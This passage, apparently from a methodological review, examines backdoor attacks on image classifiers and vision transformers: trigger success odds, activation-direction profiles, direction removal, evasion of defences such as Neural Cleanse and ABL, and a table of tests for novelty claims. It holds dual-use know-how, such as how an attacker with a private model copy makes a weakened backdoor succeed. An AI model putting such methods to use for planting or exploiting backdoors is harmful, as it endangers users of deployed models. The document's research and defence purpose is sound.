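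A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who keeps a copy of the model. If the trigger works on 5% of pictures, and attempts succeed independently, the chance that it works on at least one of 50 pictures is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The attacker can test all 50 privately on the copy and submit only one that works.

The attacker can also combine the trigger with a perturbation. Riaz and Yu started with triggered pictures that didn't activate the weakened backdoor and changed them by following the gradient towards the target class. This took about two steps on average, compared with about 30 for clean pictures on a clean model.

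This comparison changes both the picture and the model, so it can't show how much of the reduction in steps comes from the backdoor. In the cat-and-dog classifier, suppose the weakening cuts the corner's weight from 3 to 0.4. A cat that scores −0.5 now scores −0.1 with a lit corner, and a single step of 1/255 changes its label to dog. The same cat without the lit corner needs five steps on the clean classifier. Attributing the reduction to the backdoor requires a control that tests pictures with the trigger on a clean model, which Riaz and Yu don't report.

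An attacker with a copy of the model could also skip the backdoor and run all 30 steps, which takes little computation. Riaz and Yu's better argument for the backdoor is that it survives image cleaning. In their tests, reducing the number of brightness levels and blurring the pictures removed the effect of 80% of ordinary gradient attacks but only 0.05% of weakened-backdoor attacks.

Success rate is still a sensible measure for an attacker who needs the trigger to work on pictures they didn't choose, such as a photograph of a stop sign. The extra perturbation needed after adding the trigger is more relevant for an attacker who can choose the picture. A paper claiming better performance should state which attacker it assumes.

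### Looking for a new mechanism

A success rate can't show how the model produces its answer. Karayalçin and colleagues examined the activations inside vision transformers using the backdoor direction, which is the average shift in activations when the trigger is present. These transformers keep a list of numbers for each patch of the image and another list, called the class token, which collects information from the patches and determines the prediction.

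Researchers added the backdoor direction to clean pictures' activations at one layer at a time, either in the class token alone or in all tokens. For each layer, they measured the share of pictures that switched to the target class, and these shares form a profile of the backdoor. A rise in the class-token profile at some layer suggests that information about the trigger has reached the class token by then.

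Fixed triggers and faint, distributed ones gave different profiles:

- **Fixed triggers**, such as the BadNets patch and the Blended image, worked from the earliest layers when the researchers changed the activations everywhere. Changing only the class token had little effect until later.
- **Faint triggers**, such as WaNet, SSBA and BPP, reached the class token in earlier layers than fixed triggers did. For triggers that vary with the picture, changing the activations everywhere in the earliest layers worked less well than the trigger itself, since a single average shift can't match them all.

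Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a faint distributed trigger separately in each patch of the image. Fixed triggers need detectors that depend on position, because each part of the pattern looks different.

Each attack produced fairly consistent profiles. For SSBA, the class token began to respond around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets, at both 5% and 10% poisoning. The contrast between BadNets and WaNet also appeared in two other kinds of transformer. So if a new attack's profile differs from those of older attacks by more than retraining alone would produce, the model is probably processing the trigger differently.

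But a different profile may only reflect where the trigger appears in the picture. Spreading an old patch's effect over the whole picture could change the profile without adding a new idea to the attack. A fair test therefore compares the new trigger with an old one of similar size, strength and spread. A matching profile doesn't prove that two backdoors use the same mechanism either, because they can reach the class token at the same layer through different units. The evidence also covers only dirty-label attacks on transformers, so it can't yet show how clean-label attacks such as Narcissus compare.

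Removing the backdoor's direction from the weights tests whether the model depends on that direction. Removal cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. The average after removal was 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, where the Blended attack survived. Removal disabled backdoors triggered by patches as well as those triggered by faint warps, so having a removable direction doesn't by itself show that a new attack uses a new mechanism.

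A more direct test would plant an old and a new backdoor in one model, remove the old one's direction, and see whether the new trigger still works. The backdoors should have different target classes, since otherwise their directions may overlap only because both lead to the same label. Comparing directions from two separately trained models wouldn't work, because each training run produces a different arrangement of activations.

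### Getting past an old defence

Papers often present a backdoor's ability to evade existing defences as evidence that it is new. This is weak evidence, because a small change to an old attack may also evade them. Wang and colleagues defeated their own defence, Neural Cleanse, by enlarging a white square trigger.

Changing the poisoning rate can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues tested a defence called ABL against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. ABL looks for poisoned pictures by how their loss behaves early in training. With 10% of the data poisoned, all 500 pictures that ABL set aside were poisoned, but with 5% poisoned, none were. The trigger and the planting method were the same in both cases.

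A backdoor that evades one kind of defence may not evade others. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that WaNet and BPP get past defences that look for a trigger in the input, such as Neural Cleanse, but leave triggered pictures clearly separated from clean ones in the network's features. It also found that defences that examine the network's weights easily stopped recent stealthy attacks, and that researchers had rarely tested attacks against such defences.

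The choice of baseline matters here too. BackdoorBench scores each defence against each attack by

DER = (1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy) / 2

where any negative drop counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes the backdoor completely without hurting accuracy scores close to 1. Most defences scored well against BadNets, but Blended kept the scores low on all four datasets. A new attack that outlasts BadNets may therefore be no harder to stop than a blended image from 2017. A stronger test would also let the defender adapt to the new attack.

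| Claim | Experiment it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| New trigger pattern | Plant the old and new triggers in separate models and test both triggers on each | The new trigger works about as well on the model with the old backdoor |
| New way of planting | Combine each trigger with each planting method, altering the same number of pictures | With the trigger fixed, the planting method makes no difference |
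| New mechanism | Plant both backdoors in one model with different targets, then remove the old one's direction | The new trigger stops working too, while clean accuracy holds |
| Higher success rate | Match poisoning, labels, access, visibility and training, and repeat on several datasets | The lead disappears or is no larger than the variation between runs |
| Harder to defend against | Adapt the defences to the new attack, and vary the old attacks' settings | The adapted defences stop it, or an old attack evades them equally well |
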